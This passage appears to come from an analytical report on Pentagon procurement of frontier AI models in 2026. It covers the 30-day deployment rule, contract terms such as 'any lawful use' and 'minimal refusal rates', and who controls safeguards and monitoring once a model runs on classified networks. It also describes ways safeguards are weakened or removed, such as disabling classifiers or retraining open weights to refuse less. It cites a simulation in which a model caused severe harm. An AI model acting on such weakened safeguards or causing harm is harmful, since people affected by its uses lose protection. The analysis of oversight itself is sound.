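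### The 30-day rule

In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with vendors so that the newest models could be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

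GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes this as a mandate to deploy the latest models within 30 days. Hegseth's wording is a little weaker. He ordered a schedule that makes deployment within 30 days possible, but did not order authorizing officials to approve each model in that time.

Hegseth listed ATOs, testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed, and called for "rapid ATO reciprocity on behalf of pace-pushing leaders across the Department". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Much of the Risk Management Framework is the Department's own policy, so the board could probably waive parts of it, but not the legal duty of a government official to accept the risk.

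In the memo, Hegseth also told program managers to insist on documented interfaces so that another company could connect a replacement component without the main contractor's help. If they succeed, the Department could update a model used by an integrator's product without waiting for the integrator.

A simple formula gives the number of reviews that the rule could require:

reviews per year = vendors × releases per vendor × separately authorized environments

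If the Department took models from three vendors, each vendor released eight versions a year, and each version needed a separate review for each of three environments, the Department would need 72 reviews a year (3 × 8 × 3). It would need 24 if one review covered all three environments.

Eight releases a year may be an underestimate. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, a rate of about 30 a year. It is unlikely to keep that up all year, and the Pentagon might not want every model, so the higher figures in the table are closer to an upper limit.

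| Assumed releases per year | Reviews per environment | Reviews per year | Reviews open at once, if each takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vendors at 8 each | Separate in all three | 72 | About 6 |
| Three vendors at 8 each | One shared by all three | 24 | About 2 |
| Google at 30, two others at 8 each | Separate in all three | 138 | About 11 |
| Google at 30, two others at 8 each | One shared by all three | 46 | About 4 |

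Sharing reviews cuts the work by two-thirds in both cases, which is more than the Department would save by dropping one of the three vendors. Reciprocity therefore matters more as the number of vendors grows. Some local checks would still be needed because each host has its own settings and users.

Meeting the deadline would not always keep military users on the latest model either. A vendor with eight releases a year puts out a new version every six and a half weeks. If each version reaches military users after 30 days, they have the newest one only about a third of the time, for roughly two weeks before the next comes out. With an eight-week delay, they would never have it.

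### When the models arrived

Enough dates are public for GenAI.mil, the unclassified website, to compare them with officials' promises. When the site opened with Gemini on 9 December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, as Vincent recalled in August. On 22 December, the Department of Defense announced that Grok was "targeted for initial deployment in early 2026". The Department of War announced ChatGPT separately on 9 February, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

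| Model | Specific announcement | Expected | Available | Wait after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | At launch | At launch | 9 December 2025 | None |
| Grok | 22 December 2025 | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 36 weeks |
| ChatGPT | 9 February 2026 | Early July 2026, by June's estimate | 31 August 2026 | 29 weeks |
| Claude | Only the general promise of December 2025 | "Soon" | Never | |

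These waits are for a vendor's first appearance on the site. The 30-day rule is mainly about keeping models current, and Gemini is a better test of it because Google was already on the site. Google's commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GenAI.mil users got it in April. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said the military was "only eight weeks behind", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). She offered this as evidence of speed, but eight weeks is nearly twice the limit Hegseth set in January. The delay was shorter for users who tried the model in preview for several weeks before the full release.

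Dahut said Google can accredit its commercial products faster than its competitors can because it separates government users from other customers with software instead of separate data centers. If the Department enforces the 30-day criterion in procurement, companies like Google that own both the model and an approved cloud will have an advantage. A developer that depends on someone else's cloud also has to wait for that company's staff and approvals.

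Preparing the environment is the slow part of installing a model, as the Pentagon's work on ChatGPT shows. The Pentagon could not put sensitive data into the commercial service, so it needed a separate environment. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker that the preparation was "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions and prepare the data the model will use. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

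Dates for the classified networks are much harder to find. OpenAI agreed to deploy there on 27 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026). In early March, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also brought xAI into classified work and was still trying to add Google's AI. On 1 May, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) described OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools as already deployed for military scenarios.

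The clearest evidence of actual use came in September, when, according to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that people working in Maven were using newer versions of ChatGPT and also Grok. The table summarizes the public evidence for each of the eight companies.

| Company | Evidence about classified networks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT in use in Maven by September 2026 |
| SpaceX | Grok in use in Maven by September 2026 |
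| Amazon | Hosted Claude in its Top Secret cloud |
| Microsoft | Ran a model for intelligence agencies from May 2024 |
| Google | Isolated cloud authorized at IL6 in May 2025; talks about Gemini in 2026 |
| Oracle | Can sell classified cloud services; no announced date for AI models |
| NVIDIA | Models approved at IL4 and IL5 in June 2026; no announced date above that |
| Reflection | No announced date |

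Officials have described models from only two of the eight companies, OpenAI and SpaceX, as in use on the Pentagon's classified systems since the break with Anthropic. Some of the others may be in use without any announcement, but the evidence does not show that all eight are.

### Speed against testing

Michael argues for speed by pointing to the Pentagon's past reliance on one model. He asked what would have happened if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier", and said the leading company changes every month or even every week. If it had fallen behind, soldiers would have had worse tools than their opponents might have, and no quick way to change them.

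An official quoted by Vincent said they could use a paid Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems. This is strong evidence that government tools lag behind, but weak evidence about the age of their models. The official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil's lack of agents and email access, which a newer model alone would not fix.

A better reason for quick updates is that new versions sometimes correct dangerous behavior. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious software incident, two newer models caused severe harm much less often than Claude Mythos 5. A command that waited a year to update would have kept the worse model. Attackers also have more time to find tricks that work on an old model, since they can practice on the public copy.

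The case for delay is that a new version can be better on average but worse at one job. The logistics command might find that the new model writes clearer summaries but confuses two abbreviations for fuel, an error that public benchmarks would not show. A strict test requires checking about 3,000 answers. One cleared reviewer checking 200 a day would need 15 working days, or three weeks of the 30 days. Three reviewers could finish in a week, if the command could spare them.

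In the Anthropic litigation, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). They also pointed to the opaque, fast-paced way developers refine their models (MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*). Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could test a model before deploying it (Axios' *Anthropic*, 2026).

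The district court noted that by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, the worry about harmful updates applies equally to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The Department's main protection is its review of each new version, and Hegseth's memo puts that review under pressure with a 30-day deadline. He accepted the trade-off openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. His judgment is easier to defend for a tool that drafts routine memos than for one that helps plan an attack, but the deadline is the same for both.

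The Department could ease the conflict and still keep the deadline. It could offer a new version to a small group of users first, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and keep the old version running so that commands can switch back. It could also skip minor releases. Having several vendors helps because a command with two approved models can delay one vendor's update for longer testing and use the other model in the meantime.

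## Who controls a model once it is installed

Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer can't change it or switch it off remotely. The developer has three remaining ways to limit military uses: the contract terms, the safety stack (the training, filters and classifiers that limit what a model will do), and employees who work beside military users.

The Pentagon wants AI suppliers to stop limiting by contract how it uses their models. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Officials had 180 days to do this, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, which resells software to the government.

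### Contract terms

A contract still applies on an isolated network, but a developer can only object to a breach it knows about. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy, the list of forbidden uses that its customers accept, "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technically or directly see what the military did with Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, The Intercept reported.

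A developer that does learn of a breach can try to end its contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Termination would not delete the copy of the model on the classified network, so OpenAI would depend on the Department and its cloud provider to stop using it. Under most federal contracts, a supplier must also keep working while it disputes the government's conduct. An other transaction agreement can leave out that duty, but OpenAI has not published its termination clause.

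Suppliers may also hesitate to enforce their limits now that an appeals court has upheld Anthropic's exclusion. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the trade association CCIA, the dissenting judge warned that the majority's reading automatically makes a contractor a supply chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce limits the Department finds unreasonable.

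### The safety stack

The developer builds the safety measures, but whoever runs the servers controls much of them after delivery. Refusals trained into the model's weights work without a connection to the developer. Classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and answers, work only if someone installs them beside the model and leaves them on. Alerts to the developer are useless on an isolated network unless the developer has cleared staff who can read them there.

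A model can lose many of its safeguards when it is installed on a classified network. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, the monitor that scored the risk of prompts could not block anything. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company could not operate or access any classifiers after deployment, so it could influence the model only before then.

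The blogger thezvi (2026) gave a different account from the court's in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, based partly on private sources. In his account, Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests, and Anthropic engineers could monitor users' queries. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on evidence that the government did not dispute.

Government lawyers regarded the safety stack as a threat, arguing that Anthropic might have built restrictions into its software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a remote kill switch but thought the Department still had a reason to worry. "The model is unpredictable," he said, adding that everyone knew the Department would need a new one within three months (Axios'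 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). He is right to raise new versions, since a developer regains its influence each time it trains a replacement. But this concern, like the one about harmful updates, applies to every developer, and the Department can refuse the replacement.

Developers of open models have the least control. If Reflection gives the Department a model's weights, the Department's engineers can retrain it to refuse fewer requests, which is far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

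### Company staff on site

A developer can see what happens inside an isolated network only through its cleared employees, but the government controls their clearances and their access to the building and the network.

The Intercept found that OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows the company to place engineers in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. OpenAI also promised to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", but did not explain what they may see or whether they can stop anything.

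According to The Intercept, the clause requires the engineers to help government staff install and use the system. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies announced. An engineer whose success depends on users adopting the product is badly placed to police those users, although one who sits beside a planner will learn things that no one at headquarters could.

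Secrecy rules limit what a vendor's engineers can do when they see a breach. They can't describe classified details to a chief executive who has no clearance or no need to know. They could tell a cleared manager, but that manager would have to persuade the company to act without giving it the full reasons.

### What the suppliers agreed to

Anthropic prohibited two uses of its models: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Amodei objected to the surveillance in principle. He argued that current models are not reliable enough for the weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He offered to work with the Department on improving the models' reliability, but the Department did not accept.

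Anthropic's terms were otherwise permissive. Its policy for defense users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and when the Department asked in the autumn of 2025 for a term allowing any lawful use, the company was willing to drop most of the remaining limits.

The last disagreements were over wording. According to thezvi, the Department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the Department escape the promise whenever it chose. He also reports that the Department insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. His account is the most detailed available, but it is hard to check because neither side has published the drafts.

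Google's terms are public only through a leak. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). The reported text includes a sentence against using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under another clause, Google has no right to block the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the report, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" agreement to Axios.

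Read literally, the sentence on surveillance and weapons allows both uses if the oversight is "appropriate", the kind of word Anthropic's lawyers had objected to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the sentence "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The company said offering its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible approach (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

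A supplier can also refuse to work on a project. In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. That decision kept Google's engineers off the project, but it doesn't stop another contractor from using Gemini to write software for the drones.

| Supplier | Limits on use | Who controls the safety stack | How the terms became public |
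|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (excluded) | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic before delivery; no access afterwards | Court records and company statements |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Extracts that OpenAI published |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, with a sentence on surveillance and weapons | Google, but it must adjust settings on request | Press reports of a leak |
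| SpaceX (xAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Incomplete 2025 papers |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA, Reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published |

xAI has agreed to put its models on classified networks, but the government has not released that agreement. Hegseth's memo makes an any-lawful-use term likely. Companies that only host models may have terms of their own, and a model from OpenAI in another company's cloud could be subject to both sets.

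### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February 2026 and added language on 2 March, after critics said the original left gaps. The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" but lists limits. The table separates limits that would bind the Department on their own from those that repeat rules it must follow anyway.

| Provision | Does it add a limit? |
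|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control | No. The limit follows whatever the rules require |
| No high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval | No |
| Testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under a directive dated 25 January 2023 | Perhaps. The date may fix the 2023 requirement |
| Handling of private information under the Constitution, surveillance law and Department directives | No |
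| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Little, if anything |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | No |
| 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Unclear. It depends on what "surveillance" means |
| 2 March: no deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data | Probably yes |
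| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement | Yes, but OpenAI only describes it |
| Cloud-only deployment | Yes, but OpenAI only describes it |

The weapons clause adds the least. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and some weapons can go ahead after senior officials review them. The clause therefore doesn't match OpenAI's own red line, which is that no one may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

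OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to close that gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board that works without a connection, and that OpenAI's contract doesn't allow this. The argument is partly right, because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and a distant data center. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and pass them to other software that guides the weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the limit made little difference because such a model would be in the cloud anyway.

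Cloud-only deployment also doesn't by itself let OpenAI "independently verify" compliance and update its classifiers, as the company wrote it would. Claude ran in a cloud too, and Anthropic still couldn't see how it was used. To have that control, OpenAI needs its cleared staff to be able to read the classifiers' results inside the secret region, and it needs the government to let them install updates.

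#### Purchased data

The most valuable addition is the 2 March clause on purchased data, under which the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, even with data it bought. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei had warned that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

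Brad Carson, a former congressman and Army general counsel, showed how a government lawyer might get around the limit on surveillance, tracking and monitoring. Surveillance law defines "surveillance" narrowly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could claim that analyzing purchased records is something else. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque and then booked a trip to New York might count as neither. The lawyer could also claim that the phrase "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition.

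The clause names commercially acquired information, which would be almost pointless if analyzing such data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring. Courts usually avoid readings that leave words without effect. Carson's argument about one-off searches is harder to answer because it leaves the clause some meaning. A judge may never choose between the readings, since OpenAI would have to learn of the searches and then sue a major customer. Carson himself thought the new language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

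The Department accepted this wording within days of talks in which it reportedly insisted that Anthropic let it analyze large amounts of data about Americans. Either the Department reads OpenAI's clause as loosely as Carson feared, or its dispute with Anthropic had become more about trust than about data.

#### Whether the contract freezes present law

If most clauses follow existing rules, the Department could loosen them by changing its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not widen the permitted uses.

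The published text gives weak support for OpenAI's view that its contract freezes the rules. The only rule it dates is the 2023 weapons directive, in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation or policy without a date. The privacy sentence names several laws, also without dates, and "applicable" directives, which normally means those in force at the time. thezvi reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's view, though he could see a case for it with the dated directive. An unpublished clause could freeze the rules, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing it.

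#### Who decides what the model may refuse

A contract that allows use for all lawful purposes could conflict with a model that refuses lawful requests. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic negotiations believed that term, without exceptions, would make it unlawful for the company to deliberately build in such refusals. He didn't vouch for that legal view, but their belief in it explains why they fought so hard over the wording.

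OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and won't supply models without safeguards. This claim comes from the company's explanation of the contract, not from the clauses it published. The 27 February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might settle the point, but the government redacted all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because those papers are incomplete.

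### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

P00003, the disputed contract version that the government released to The Intercept, includes a plan to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and said it was not the final version. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft but said he wasn't sure.

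Both parties deny that the wording is in force. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company rejected the Department's proposal and "has never agreed" to such language. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's narrower statement would also be true if an earlier, replaced version had contained the phrase.

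Their explanation is plausible, because an agency can easily release the wrong file and the two denials agree on the main point. But The Intercept, which disclosed that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, had asked for final documents only, and the lawyer's first answer supported its reading. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out the text, so readers can't check what replaced the clause. On the present evidence, the Department asked for minimal refusals, but outsiders can't confirm what it got.

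The phrase could mean anything from a modest change to a drastic one. Consumer ChatGPT won't help rank targets for a drone strike, so a military planner would need a version that refuses less. Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that its ordinary model might refuse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the wording probably means "little or no safeguards". A contract could avoid the ambiguity by listing which subjects the model should help with and which it should still refuse.

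### The case for any-lawful-use terms

The case for these terms is that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the laws that limit the military, but they don't elect the heads of AI companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the Department's demand a "common-sense request" that would keep the company from jeopardizing critical operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

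Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. Thayer (2026) stressed the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration. Emil Michael gave an example in court, saying that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing an incoming attack would not have time to make that call.

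Having several suppliers strengthens, in one respect, the argument for relying on the law rather than on company limits. If eight companies each wrote their own limits, an operations center would have to follow eight policies, which the companies could revise at different times, whereas the law gives all of them one standard.

The charge of a veto does not describe Anthropic's position well. The company could not stop anyone from using an installed model, and the district court found no evidence that it had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Michael's example is a good reason to refuse terms that depend on a phone call, but a fixed limit that both sides know in advance causes less trouble. Planners already work with equipment that can't do everything, and they can choose another tool before the operation starts.

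### The case against

The strongest objection to an any-lawful-use term is that old laws may restrict too little. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes before software could combine millions of purchased records into profiles, so the term can give the military a power that is legal only because no legislator foresaw it.

The Department also decides for itself what is lawful. Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans" seems simple but takes teams of lawyers to interpret. On a classified network, the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, so government lawyers usually make the final decision. A supplier that sets its own limits is one of the few outsiders who can object before a use begins, and that check disappears if every supplier accepts the term.

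Company limits are a poor substitute for public oversight, though. Developers can't see most uses, and their policies change with their commercial interests. OpenAI's terms banned military uses until 2024, and Google later dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's use of AI, also objects to leaving such limits to corporations, because decisions about war are the state's responsibility. Congress could set public limits instead, but Axios reported in April 2026 that lawmakers were far from passing any.

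Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance deserve separate answers. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly a warning about the reliability of its product, and a contract term allowing any lawful use doesn't make the model more reliable. The Department could run its own tests and then accept or reject the warning. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is a political judgment, and an elected government has a better claim than the company to make it, provided it does so openly.

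### Choosing between models with different terms

GenAI.mil and Maven now each offer more than one model, so these terms are relevant to a user's choice between them. Michael described the choice as one of performance. Vincent wrote that Michael told reporters Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

Suppose an officer protecting a base wants to search purchased phone-location records for Americans who pass its gates often. The clause of 2 March probably rules this out with ChatGPT. The reported terms for Gemini allow it if it is lawful and has appropriate oversight, and the limits for Grok are unknown. The officer's legal authority is the same in all three cases, but the contractual limits may depend on which model the officer chooses.

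In Maven, an officer may not know which model produced an answer. Someone has to turn each contract's terms into settings, such as ones that send certain tasks only to certain models. Without such settings, a user could break a supplier's terms without knowing they exist. Neither the Department nor Palantir has said publicly whether it uses them.

Refusals also matter less when a second model is available. If each of three models refused one in ten requests of some kind, and their refusals were unrelated, all three would refuse only one request in 1,000. Real refusals overlap, so the figure would be higher, but the practical limit would still depend on the most permissive model. One company's restrictions therefore pose little risk to a commander with several models, which weakens the argument about a wartime veto. They also do little to constrain the Department.

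Having several vendors to choose from also puts pressure on the suppliers. At the February meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A company with strict terms may lose users to a rival even if its model is slightly better. OpenAI said it had asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company, which would have reduced this pressure. Two months later, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, so either the Department did not offer Google the same control or Google did not insist on it.

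## How dependence on one supplier forms

A commander with several approved models can work around one company's refusals, but only if moving the work to another model is quick and cheap. Signing more contracts doesn't ensure this, because a customer can also be tied to a supplier by the cloud that holds its data, the software around the model, the files and habits its users build up, and the security paperwork. Any one of these can make it hard to leave, even if the others don't.

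### The layers of lock-in

The cloud host stores the data and runs the software that uses it. If the logistics command keeps its secret reports in one company's secret region, moving to a second cloud means copying the reports, rewriting any software that uses the first cloud's own tools, and getting a new authorization to operate (ATO). *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

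Software licenses can raise the price of leaving a cloud. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) describes vendors that charge extra when a customer runs their software in another company's cloud. Pentagon officials told GAO that such practices affected what they paid and which cloud companies they chose. GAO found that the Department's guidance and plans did not address how to reduce the harm. A November 2024 GAO report on six federal agencies found that at three of them, a vendor had required or encouraged the agency to run its software on the vendor's own cloud. At one, a contractor that had moved the agency's data into a vendor's cloud made the agency pay to regain ownership of the data when the contract ended. Six agencies are too few to show how common these practices are.

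The Pentagon is heavily exposed to such terms. In May 2026 it announced a five-year agreement, worth about $9.7 billion, to buy Microsoft software through Dell, according to the Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Switching AI models would not change its dependence on Microsoft software.

The integrator's software runs on top of the cloud. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and the tools that turn it into suggested targets.

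Palantir got this position because an earlier supplier left. Google was the main company behind Project Maven when it began in 2017, and more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google's managers refused to cancel the contract but later declined to seek another. The Pentagon therefore had time to find a replacement. Palantir took over the work and now owns the platform.

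The model is usually the easiest layer to replace. A program sends it text and gets text back, so in the simplest case an engineer only has to change the address the program sends text to. In practice, models differ in how much text they accept and in the format they use to call other software, so engineers also have to rewrite some of the program.

Fine-tuning a model for a particular job ties the customer to it more closely. If the logistics command fine-tuned ChatGPT on its secret reports, it could not use the resulting weights in Gemini. It could still train a replacement on the reports, the staff's corrections and the test questions, provided it had kept them and had the right to use them. Toh and Mullins think the new dependence lies in data.

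Users also tie themselves to a supplier when they write prompts that suit one model and build agents, small programs in which a model carries out a series of steps. In its May 2026 release, the War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil after five months, when Gemini was the only frontier model on the site. If there were 200,000 and each took an hour to check against a new model, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to check them all. Most are probably abandoned experiments that nobody would move. Even so, this dependence on Google formed in less than half a year without anyone planning it.

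Staff also learn how to phrase questions for a particular model and which of its answers to distrust. Some of that knowledge is wrong for the next model. For example, an analyst who has learned to trust one model on ship names may trust its replacement too soon.

Security authorization adds to lock-in because the existing system already has it, while a rival must obtain its own. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, estimates that getting an authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months in all three military departments. Courtney adds that Army approval for an office network does not cover devices in the field. If the estimate is about right, a rival whose model is ahead for six months would spend at least half of that lead waiting for authorization.

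### When it makes sense to stay

These ties can be added up:

switching cost = re-authorization + rework + retesting + retraining

Rework covers software, prompts and agents. Retesting covers the behavior of the new model on the customer's own tasks, and retraining covers the staff. A buyer who cares only about value should leave when

yearly gain from the new supplier × years the gain lasts > switching cost

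The figures below are invented for the logistics command.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Change the model, keep the platform | Change platform and host |
|---|---|---|
| Re-authorization | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Rework | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Retesting | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Retraining | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.6 | 6.0 |

Suppose a better supplier would be worth $2 million a year to the command. The command would recover the cost of changing only the model in about ten months, and the cost of changing the platform in three years. If the leading AI company changes as often as Emil Michael says, no model's lead lasts three years, so a sensible command would keep its platform each time the lead changed. It might keep its model too. A command's decision to stay with a supplier is therefore weak evidence that the supplier is the best one.

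The platform's owner can also estimate what it would cost the command to leave. Over a three-year contract, it could charge up to nearly $2 million a year more than a rival before leaving became cheaper for the command. It could also let its service decline by a similar amount. This is the ordinary commercial harm of lock-in, and it can occur without any dispute or refusal.

### Several models on one host

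The sum above leaves out the risk of losing a supplier altogether. Suppose that in any year each model has a 5 percent chance (p = 0.05) of becoming unavailable, because its developer withdraws it, officials exclude it or testers find a serious fault. Suppose the cloud host has a 2 percent chance (q = 0.02) of failing, through a security breach, a lost authorization or a dispute of its own. Both numbers are illustrative. With k models on the same host, the chance of having no model is

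q + (1 − q)pᵏ

If the models share one host, the user loses access when the host fails or when every model fails. If each model has its own host, each pair of model and host has a 6.9 percent chance of failing, and the user loses access only if every pair fails.

| Arrangement | Chance of having no model in a year |
|---|---|
| One model | 6.9% |
| Two models on one host | 2.2% |
| Three models on one host | 2.0% |
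| Two models on separate hosts | 0.5% |
| Three models on separate hosts | 0.03% |
| Three models on separate hosts, all behind one integrator with a 1 percent chance of failure | 1.0% |

If all the models share a host, the risk of being without a model can't fall below 2 percent, however many the customer adds. Two models on separate hosts carry about a quarter of the risk of three, or even eight, on a single host. If being without a model for a year would cost the command $50 million, adding a second model on the same host would reduce its expected loss by about $2.3 million a year. Adding a third there would save only about $0.1 million more a year, while moving the second model to its own host instead would save about $0.9 million.

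The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated and that the spare model is ready to use, but either assumption may be wrong. Like the shared host, a poisoned web page in several developers' training data or a contract term that several of them reject can affect multiple vendors at once, so adding vendors can't reduce the risk below the chance of such a shared failure. A spare model without an ATO is no help for the first few months, when a commander may need it most.

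The eight companies in the May 2026 announcement look less diverse by this measure. OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection have no classified cloud of their own, so their models have to run on government machines or in another company's cloud, most likely one of the four cloud providers on the same list. TechSpot notes that this lets the Pentagon use secure clouds it already has, which is surely faster than building new ones, but it also makes it likely that vendors will share hosts. Most of the money under the Pentagon's main cloud contracts goes to Amazon and Microsoft, so much of the secret work may depend mainly on those two hosts.

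The Pentagon's move from Claude to ChatGPT may have changed the developer but kept the same cloud host. Claude ran in Amazon's classified cloud. In March 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had agreed to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. The Pentagon hasn't said where the copy of ChatGPT in Maven runs. Microsoft could be an alternative host, since it has already run an OpenAI model for the intelligence agencies. Using the same model in both clouds would protect the Pentagon against a failure at Amazon, but not against a dispute with OpenAI.

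Companies promise customers freedom to choose suppliers for the layers they don't sell themselves. When Oracle joined the eight, it said the Department could deploy "any model, without vendor lock-in". That fairly describes what a neutral host offers, but the customer still depends on Oracle for hosting.

Palantir benefits from the Pentagon's strategy in a similar way. Competition among models strengthens the Pentagon's position with OpenAI and Google but not with Palantir. In the table, three models on three hosts lose most of their safety when they all depend on one integrator, even one that is more reliable than any host. In return, an integrator that connects to many models makes each of them cheaper to replace. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace Palantir, and nothing public suggests that it has a second system ready.

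### Two engine makers for one fighter

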